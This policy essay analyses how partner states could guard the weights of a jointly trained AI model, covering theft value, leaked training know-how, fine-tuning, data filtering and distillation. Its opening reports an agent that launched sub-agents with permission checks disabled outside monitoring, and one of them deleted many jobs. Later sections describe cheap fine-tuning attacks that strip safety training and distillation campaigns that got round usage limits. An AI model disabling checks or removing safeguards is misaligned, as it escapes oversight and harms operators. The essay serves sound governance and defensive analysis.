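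AI agents make this kind of supervision harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's logging and automated monitoring did not cover the employee's use of AI. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it. It discovered the agents only because of the deletions. Someone sitting beside the employee would have seen them type an ordinary request. An agent that copied a file instead might have gone unnoticed, so custodians from rival states would need to monitor each other's agents as well as each other.

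## What a copy is worth to a state that leaves

If a partner gets a copy of the weights out and then leaves the project, it saves the time it would need to train an equally good model. How much time it saves depends on how many chips it has and how fast training methods improve. The copy is also worth less if anyone can download a similar model.

### The same state with and without the weights

Suppose the departing state has 10,000 chips at home, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and wants a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train. Together the chips perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the run takes

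10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 290 days

A state that leaves with the weights could have the model running within days, and could use all 10,000 of its chips to run it or to start training a successor. Without them, it would spend most of a year training its own model, and its chips could do little else in the meantime.

A run of 10²⁶ operations is a realistic size for a strong model. Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The company's very strongest models may be exceptions that took more.

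The real delay would probably be longer than 290 days, because developers run many experiments before the final training run. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on computing for the final run of its V3 model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites analysts' estimates that DeepSeek spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. DeepSeek also used that hardware for other work, so the difference between the two figures overstates the cost of the experiments, but a state without an experienced team would have to run many experiments of its own.

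But training methods improve, so matching a given model takes fewer operations each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a run that starts a year from now would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the 10,000 chips would finish it in 48 days.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three lower estimates, from a little under threefold to about fourfold a year. The table compares threefold and sixfold improvement for states with different numbers of chips.

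| Chips | Start today | Start in a year, methods 3 times as efficient | Start in a year, methods 6 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 96 days | 48 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 5 days |

A copy saves the most time for a state with few chips, but that state is also the least able to use it on a large scale. A state with 100,000 chips would save about a month, plus the time it would have spent on experiments.

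A state that has just left without a copy would gain little by waiting for better methods. If it waited a year and then took 48 days to build its model, it would finish after 413 days, four months later than if it had started at once. Even if methods improved sixfold in a year, its best plan would be to wait about ten weeks, and it would finish only two weeks sooner than if it had not waited. A stolen copy of a new model would therefore save this state about nine months, while a copy of a year-old model might save only seven weeks.

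A state with few chips might also improve its AI more slowly than the leading companies do. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little or even do harm in small training runs, and become worthwhile only in large ones. In his made-up example, one design is 1.1 times as efficient as the alternative at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵.

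### How many chips it takes to run a copy

A one-terabyte model fits in the memory of one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each. It needs two servers if they use the older H100, which has 80 gigabytes. If the state stores each weight in four bits instead of eight, the model shrinks to 500 gigabytes and fits on one H100 server.

The model also needs memory to keep a working record of each user's conversation, so that it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every new token. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that for Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, this record takes up roughly 280 megabytes at about 8,500 tokens. An agent working through 128,000 tokens of code and notes would therefore need about 4.2 gigabytes.

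Once the weights are loaded, the H200 server has 128 gigabytes left, enough for about 30 such agents. A second server could share the same copy of the weights and use all its memory for records, raising the total to about 300. These are upper limits, because the software needs some memory too.

A larger operation is limited by how fast its chips can produce tokens. To produce each token, the chips have to read the weights and the record of every conversation they are serving. They read the weights once for all the conversations together, so a site with many users does less reading per user, but each long record adds to the reading. Epoch AI calculates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could produce about 400,000 tokens a second in answer to fairly short requests. Its lowest estimate for the world's 3.4 million chips of this generation, which assumes requests of 128,000 tokens, works out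 to about 10,600 tokens a second per rack.

Ten thousand GB200 chips would fill 139 racks. If each user needs 35 tokens a second, they could serve about 1.6 million people asking short questions at once, or run about 42,000 agents on long tasks. A million such agents would need about 240,000 chips. The GB200 is faster than the chips in the training example, so a state with older hardware could support fewer users or agents with the same number of chips.

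A departing state could therefore give its ministries and many of its citizens a chatbot, but it could not run an automated workforce as large as a country with far more chips could. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates that the hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Most states would have a small share of that hardware. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, which leaves about 18 per cent for everyone else.

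Pooling chips limits how much a defector can use the model. If Germany had put most of its chips into a shared site in Texas and then left with the weights, it would have the whole model but only the chips still in Germany to run it on. It would fall further behind if the other partners stopped it from buying more. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times while its computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If Germany began with 1 per cent of the world's capacity to run agents and bought no new chips, its share would fall to about 0.2 per cent after a year of growth at that rate.

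The host is an exception, because it could seize the shared chips along with the weights. Some harmful uses also need very little computing power. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, worked out flaws in Firefox from fixes that had not yet reached users, and built working attacks on six versions of the browser for about $1,000 each. A government could do a lot of damage by hacking with a stolen model on a few servers, so pooled chips are less reassuring to partners who fear misuse than to those who fear a rival's economy pulling ahead.

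### Why successful restraint makes theft more rewarding

If everyone is free to train models, a stolen one soon loses much of its value. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks in October 2026. The gap may differ for other skills, but a thief could expect a public substitute for at least some uses within a year.

Suppose that using the joint facility's model instead of the best public one is worth 10 points a month, and public models close the gap steadily over six and a half months. A copy stolen on the first day is worth

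10 × 6.5 ÷ 2 ≈ 33 points

Now suppose that an agreement stops outside training, so public models do not improve for three years. The copy is then worth 10 × 36 = 360 points, about eleven times as much. The agreement gives both members and states that never joined more reason to steal the original, because it prevents anyone from training a substitute.

This argument assumes that the agreement prevents outsiders from training a substitute. Forethought's draft treaty would require approval only for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and most of the 2026 Claude models took less than a tenth of that to train. With such a threshold, outsiders could keep training models of similar quality, and a stolen copy might lose value almost as fast as it would without a treaty.

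The partners could set a lower ceiling, but they would have to keep lowering it as training methods improved. If methods improved sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 4.6 × 10²³ in three years, and 10,000 chips could train it in 32 hours. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, says since June the company has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶.

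A limit on a model's measured ability would not need the same adjustment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not cover the later stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on ability would also be hard to apply to a secret model, since inspectors would have to find the model before they could test it.

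Anthropic's disclosure worried some supporters of agreements based on computing power. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, called it "really bad news" for most of the proposed frameworks. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing power the more dangerous abilities require. Nesov reasons that if Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, matching it with the better methods available later in 2026 would still take about 10²⁶. This is a reasonable defence of such agreements for now, but each further improvement in methods will weaken it.

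Even a strict agreement would protect the value of a copy only until a state could train an equivalent in secret. Suppose inspectors reliably find any cluster of more than 1,000 chips, and a secret project uses 1,000 for 90 days. The project could perform about 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 1/32 of 10²⁶. Sixfold improvement a year would close that gap in about two years, and threefold improvement in just over three. The three-year example above is plausible, though towards the upper end of this range.

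Methods might improve more slowly if the agreement prevented the large training runs in which developers test them. McCandlish expects progress could speed up instead, even without much larger runs, as AI takes over more of the research. In that case, a stolen copy might also help its new owner develop better methods and train a successor.

The 360 points also compare the thief with a state that has no access to the joint model. A loyal member already has access, and the facility keeps improving what it offers. A member that leaves with a copy gives this up for a model that stays the same unless the member can improve it alone. Under a strict agreement, it would also have nowhere else to get the next model. A member that trusts the host therefore has little to gain from leaving, however valuable the copy would be to an outsider.

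But a partner can steal a copy and stay, keeping the copy as insurance against being locked out. If a partner thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the host will cut it off soon after the model is finished, this insurance is worth about 1.6 points when public models catch up quickly and 18 points when the agreement holds them back. A host that threatens to suspend access gives its partners more reason to take a copy beforehand. Reliable access probably discourages this kind of theft as much as another guard would.

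The copy keeps its full value only if the theft also stays secret. If the other partners discovered it, they might publish the model, or abandon the agreement and resume training on their own. Public models would then start to catch up, and the thief would be closer to the 33-point case. Under strict restraint, a state therefore gains much more from a hidden copy than from leaving openly. This is a problem for the partners because inspectors are least likely to find hidden copies.

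### Know-how is harder to contain than weights

Seconded engineers will also take home what they have learned about training. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied how AI developers might protect such "algorithmic insights", which they define as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They consulted 20 experts and found the insights harder to protect than weights.

A stolen weights file gives the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen method gives what the study calls a "generative advantage", because the thief can use it in one model after another. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. A company that stole this technique before its publication could have made every later language model it trained more useful, though it would still have needed chips, data and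 skilled engineers to train them.

Methods also take up very little space. Workshop participants said that some of the most important ones, such as the attention mechanism behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Limits on outgoing data don't protect methods, because a page of notes would pass through even a very strict limit in under a second.

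Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal insights. Six add to RAND's earlier work on weights, including questioning former employees, drawing information out of current staff and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts worried most about people, particularly employees who reveal something by accident, and thought even amateurs could exploit former employees.

The study's main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing the research so that few people know all of it. At the second-highest level of protection, an organisation would also restrict foreign travel, require staff to take holidays so that a replacement might notice irregularities, and plant false information to trace leaks. At the highest level, some staff would live on site, and nobody would work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Even then, completely isolating the insights would be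 "extremely difficult, possibly even infeasible". The experts broadly agreed that such measures were costly but disagreed about whether the benefits justified them.

Compartments would suit a joint facility badly. They protect against one employee who knows too much, but a government with nine engineers in nine compartments could call them home and combine what they know. If the partners prevented this by keeping each state out of some compartments, no state could see all the research, and seeing what the others are doing is one of the main reasons to train jointly. The facility also could not ban travel for seconded staff, who will eventually return to their own governments.

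Kaplan thinks better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do. For a state with 100,000 chips, the weights of one model may therefore be worth less than knowing how to train it. With that knowledge, the state could train an equivalent in about a month and then build something better. Strict custody of the weights would do little to hold back such a state after it left, so it is reasonable to ask whether the partners should guard them at all.

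A state with only 1,000 chips would need nearly eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations, even with a complete account of the facility's methods, but it could run a stolen model at once. Inspectors who watch for large clusters of chips can limit the use of leaked methods, but not of leaked weights. Custody of the weights therefore still matters after the methods have leaked, mainly because it restrains outsiders and members with few chips.

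An agreement could even make the methods public. Plan A, a proposal that backslashN discusses, would publish them and have inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. The partners would no longer need to hide research from one another, and no state would gain by sending engineers to memorise it. But publication would also help secret projects, which would need smaller clusters as methods improved. Another participant in the discussion concluded from Anthropic's figures that secret projects are easier than Plan A assumes, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

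The partners could also protect methods less strictly than weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that an organisation might reasonably choose the fourth of RAND's five levels for its weights and only the second for its insights. Guarding the weights would also protect some of the methods, because someone who has the weights may be able to work out techniques used to make the model. This seems sensible for a joint facility, provided that inspectors can still find secret training runs. Each model's weights would need the strictest protection until a state could train an equally capable model on a cluster too small for inspectors to notice.

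## Whether limits on a model survive fine-tuning and distillation

A partner that holds the weights, by theft or by licence, can fine-tune the model. A partner that can only use the model can collect its answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Either method could give a state a model that the other partners never approved.

### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning repeats the original training procedure on a much smaller scale. For the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, fine-tuning on ten million tokens took a millionth of the 6 × 10²⁵ operations used in the full training run.

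Reinforcement learning costs more because the model has to produce its own training material. Suppose a ministry wants a model that is better at repairing the software in its power grid, and collects 10,000 problems whose solutions a program can check. The model makes 16 attempts at each, of 5,000 tokens apiece. The training program then shifts the weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The attempts come to 800 million tokens, and each token takes two operations per weight to write and six to learn from:

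10¹² × 8 × 10⁸ × (2 + 6) = 6.4 × 10²¹ operations

That is still only about a ten-thousandth of the original run. Sixty-four chips would need three days at the speed assumed before. In practice they would probably take longer, because chips are usually less efficient at generating tokens than at training on them. Commercial efforts, such as Mistral's three extra weeks of training for Large 4, can be much larger.

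A partner without the weights could still use a fine-tuning service of the kind Kembery and colleagues suggest.

### How easily safeguards come off

Anyone who holds the weights can remove most safeguards cheaply. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten carefully chosen examples were enough to compromise a model's safety training for less than $0.20. The UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen examples could remove safeguards in a few minutes.

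The usual explanation is that safety training teaches a model to refuse requests without erasing the knowledge it would need to comply, so further training can undo the refusal.

The $0.20 attack used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so keeping the weights at a central facility would not have prevented it. But an operator can screen the examples a customer sends, test the new version before anyone uses it, and delete it if it fails. The operator can do none of this once a partner fine-tunes the model on its own machines.

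European rules do little about such small changes. Gomes points out that under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a developer's obligations only if the modification is significant. Removing safeguards takes too little computing to count. A founding treaty that required approval only above some number of operations would miss the same changes, so the partners would need a rule that covered every change to the weights.

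### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Researchers first tried to make finished models resist fine-tuning. The best-known attempt, which Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, simulated attacks during training and adjusted the weights so that the attacks had little effect. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) left this method out of its comparison because it was expensive and delicate. Earlier tests had also found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. Other methods of this type generally failed within several hundred fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once.

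O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning dangerous material in the first place. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. They used a milder version only in the final stage, where a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed.

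They then tested the models on questions about harmless biology that stands in for weapons knowledge. When the models had to judge each answer option separately, the filtered ones did no better than chance. In other subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

The researchers tried to undo the filtering by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with safeguards added after training.

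Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would cost less than $100. Their estimate looks right, because by the rule of six operations per weight per token, reversing it takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, or nine hours on one chip.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker very little. They think finding good training material may be harder, because the dataset they used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That might stop a small criminal group, but a government with its own biologists could probably assemble a better dataset.

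The filter did better at preventing accidental restoration of the knowledge. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia text, the missing knowledge did not return, whereas a leading safeguard of the older type quickly stopped working. Partners could therefore let an honest licensed holder adapt a filtered model to unrelated work with less risk of restoring the knowledge by mistake.

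### What the 2026 results add

A filter that works on whole documents must either throw away a news article because of one dangerous paragraph or keep the paragraph with the rest. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

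The figure of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model had learned, not how much fine-tuning it would take to teach it medicine afterwards. To measure that, Rathi and Radford compared their filtered model with one that had learned medicine and then undergone "unlearning", a treatment meant to remove the knowledge. The filtered model needed about 13 times as much fine-tuning as the unlearned one to catch up with an unfiltered model.

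Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also trained the model against the material they had filtered out. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they added one step that made the model slightly worse at predicting medical documents. At 1.03 billion weights, this model needed 20 times as much medical fine-tuning as one with filtering alone to predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model.

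Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. This made the models worse at tasks such as predicting how a mutation affects a virus, but left their other abilities largely unchanged. Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing proteins restored its performance for $47 to $79 in computing.

The table compares the amount of fine-tuning needed with the amount of original training.

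| Work | Model | Withheld material | Fine-tuning to restore it | Share of original training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Language, 6.9 billion weights | Biological-threat knowledge | About 305 million tokens | 0.06% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering only | Language, 1.03 billion weights | Medicine | 0.10 million tokens | 0.0005% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering plus training against it | Language, 1.03 billion weights | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens | 0.010% |
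| Maiwald and colleagues | Protein, 3 billion weights | Viral proteins | Up to 1.4 billion tokens | 0.4% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the researchers tested recovery in different ways. A model may learn to predict medical articles long before it can answer medical questions. In Glarou and Jaggi's longest attack, the model they had trained against medicine was still worse at medical questions than the model with filtering alone. *TamperBench* (2026), which ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models, criticizes the field more generally for inconsistent choices of attacks and measures.

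Even the highest share in the table, 0.4 per cent, would not deter a government. For a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, that is 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which 1,000 chips could perform in about a week.

It is unclear whether the share would stay the same for a model that large. Maiwald and colleagues found that bigger models took more computing to restore, and think this could become a serious obstacle for much bigger ones. Rathi and Radford found that bigger models needed a smaller share of their original training. The findings may conflict because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

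In Glarou and Jaggi's results, their method's advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times to 20 as their models grew from 113 million weights to 1.03 billion. This is less encouraging than it looks, because the main reason was that filtering alone took a smaller share of the original training to undo. Undoing their method also took a smaller share, falling from about 0.017 per cent for the smallest model to 0.010 per cent for the largest.

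### Which abilities the partners could withhold

Filtering works best on precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data, such as how to handle a particular virus. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it cannot remove general tendencies, such as a willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate afterwards.

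Hacking is probably more a general skill than a body of facts. A model finds flaws in software by understanding how programs work, so a filter that removed this ability would also remove much of the programming skill the partners wanted. They could leave collections of ready-made attacks out of the training data, but a capable model might work out similar attacks itself.

A filtered model can also use knowledge supplied with the question. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer, the models did well on questions they otherwise answered poorly. An additional safeguard blocked this, but no defence they tested withstood supplied documents and fine-tuning together. A government with a classified biology library could connect it to a jointly approved model without changing the model's weights.

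Fine-tuning on permitted material may also restore a related ability that had been removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on measurements from non-viral proteins only. This closed 63 per cent of its gap with the original unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations. The Wikipedia result is therefore less reassuring when a partner's biology institute fine-tunes the model than when its tax office does.

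Another approach is to train the dangerous knowledge into a small, separate set of weights, which the developer can remove before handing over the model. As Maiwald and colleagues explain, the developer then has two versions, one for trusted users and one for everyone else. A joint facility could give every partner the reduced version and keep the removed part under split custody. Several governments could then approve use of the removed part for vaccine research, for example, but it would also be a small, very valuable file that someone could steal.

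### Training another model on the answers

In distillation, developers send questions to a stronger model (the teacher), select the useful answers and fine-tune a weaker model (the student) on them. They don't need the teacher's weights, so keeping the only copy of those weights at the facility would not prevent distillation.

In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small case of distillation. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on them. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, eight chips could have done the training in under an hour.

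*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. Chinese companies now have software that automates the process and specialists who prepare the material. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to reuse the result of one expensive query.

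### The dispute between Washington and Beijing

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies allege that these companies had extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it greatly reduced their costs.

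According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through resellers known as "transfer stations", which bypassed restrictions on Chinese customers. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions, and when an American company blocked one route, software switched to another.

The advisory's dates don't match its list of models. It says DeepSeek drew on a dozen American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But the dozen include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, and R1 was first released in January 2025. The newer American models might be listed because DeepSeek used them to train later versions of its models, but that wouldn't explain the dates.

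The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable was available for only about a month between its launch in June and the publication of K3's weights on 27 July, because the American government had ordered its suspension. If the agencies are right, Fable's answers probably shaped only the last stages of K3's training, although Moonshot had allegedly also been using earlier Claude models.

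American and Chinese officials had already discussed the matter in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reports. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not itself illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to build competing systems.

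A US official familiar with the talks said Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The alleged ten billion tokens would be only 0.1 per cent of a ten-trillion-token training run, so the companies still had to build a capable base model with their own chips and data. But developers use relatively few tokens in the later stages that teach a model to reason or act as an agent, so ten billion good ones could matter a great deal there.

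### How much a student learns

Before releasing R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek used it to curate about 800,000 examples and fine-tuned an existing Qwen model with 32 billion weights on them. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6 per cent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 79.8 per cent for R1, which was about twenty times its size. DeepSeek also trained the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, without R1's examples, and that version solved only 47 per cent.

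On graduate-level science questions, the student scored 62.1 per cent and R1 scored 71.5 per cent. The student therefore came close to its teacher on tests of the skill DeepSeek had targeted, but it would not necessarily match R1 at everything.

A partner with access to a joint model might gain less from distilling it than DeepSeek did from distilling R1. DeepSeek could train its student model on R1's full written reasoning, but the operator of a joint model can hide the reasoning and return only the final answer. This may be why the American agencies list attempts to extract models' reasoning among the more advanced tactics. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's working notes to reduce outgoing data, which would also make the answers less useful for training another model.

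There is less evidence that distillation works for weak student models or for long, difficult tasks. When Shrestha and colleagues trained their damaged models on the complete model's answers, the models recovered their skill at multiple-choice questions much better than their skill at writing code or solving problems step by step. Reuters reports that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities but can transfer selected skills to smaller systems that are cheaper to run.

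A partner may want only some of the joint model's skills. A state that fears being cut off could train a public model such as Kimi K3 on the joint model's answers about code, medicine or military planning. It would then have a substitute for part of the service, and inspectors would have no stolen file to find.

Distillation does not pass on knowledge that the teacher lacks, so filtering the joint model's training data would still limit what a student could learn from it. A student trained on the joint model's answers would not inherit safeguards outside the weights, such as classifiers, and the partner would decide what that student refused to do.

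### What detection and usage limits can do

The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend that companies watch for new accounts that immediately hit their usage limits, subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic and other signs of automated collection. They also want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare records, because a campaign spread across several providers may look ordinary to each one.

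Little public evidence exists on how well detection works. If the agencies' account is accurate, the campaigns lasted nearly two years despite the companies' attempts to block them, so detection has made distillation harder but has not stopped it.

Usage limits are easy to get round with enough accounts. At 50 answers a day per account, collecting 10,750 examples would take one account 215 days, but 100 accounts a little over two days.

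A joint facility would know its users, so a partner would have less need for false accounts and less chance of hiding behind them. But the partner might be able to collect training data through ordinary use. Suppose 100,000 officials in one country each ask the model 20 questions a day and receive 1,000-token answers. Their government could save all the answers, which would give it two billion tokens a day to train its own model on. Even a perfect detector of suspicious requests would flag none of them, because every request would be genuine.

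The operator could limit the number of answers, but this would make the service less useful to the partners who paid for it. A ban on saving answers would be equally awkward, since a ministry may have to keep records of the advice it relied on.

The agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. A company might risk doing this to an anonymous reseller. If the host of a joint facility did it to a partner, the partner's officials might act on deliberately weakened advice. Once partners knew the operator could do this, they would have reason to doubt every answer they received. A joint facility would be better off ruling the practice out.

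Gomes lists watermarking among the software defences against distillation. A hidden pattern in the joint model's answers might show up in a student model trained on them, which would be evidence of distillation. Investigators could look for the pattern if a partner released the student or offered it to the public, but not if the student ran only inside a defence ministry.

### Whether joint approval could be enforced

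The partners could agree that nobody may fine-tune the model, or use its answers to train another, without joint approval. Belfield would let regulators use independent tests to decide whether a developer may deploy a powerful model. A joint facility could test each fine-tuned version the same way, including with any documents and software tools that users planned to attach to it.

Limits would be easiest to enforce if the facility kept the only copy of the weights and fine-tuned it for the partners. Partners would have to send their examples to the facility to change the weights, and the operator could withhold any version that failed its tests. The partners would still need a check on the host, which could fine-tune its own version on the same machines. Seconded staff could review and sign the programs allowed to change the weights.

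A partner might object to showing rivals its training examples, especially if the examples came from military records. Protected hardware could train the model on encrypted examples and release the new version only to the testers, who could then look for dangerous abilities without reading the records. The testers could still miss an ability they did not think to look for.

Split custody could give the founders a real vote on fine-tuning. They would send their key shares only to protected machines running an approved program, which could either answer questions or carry out one agreed training run. This would work only while the hardware kept the weights hidden, because a host that extracted them could fine-tune the model without anyone's approval. Fine-tuning directly on secret shares would be even slower than using them to answer questions.

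With licensed copies, an approval requirement would work only if the holder's machines could block unapproved training programs. The chips Gomes proposes would cap unapproved computing, but a cap alone could not separate fine-tuning from ordinary use. Fine-tuning a model on ten million tokens takes as many operations as generating thirty million, or 30,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each, which a busy ministry might need in a morning. The chips would therefore have to detect what kind of program was running, and a holder could still copy the weights to chips without such controls.

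Nobody could enforce joint approval once the weights were openly released. The partners could refuse to certify a modified version, or make companies liable for harm it caused, as Gomes suggests, but neither measure would restrain a foreign government.

No form of custody would give the partners much control over distillation once a government had received enough answers from the joint model. That government could train a student model on its own chips, starting from a model that anyone could download, and inspectors at the joint facility would never see it. To prevent this, the partners would have to monitor fairly small training runs in each other's countries, which is much more intrusive than watching for the large clusters that frontier training requires.
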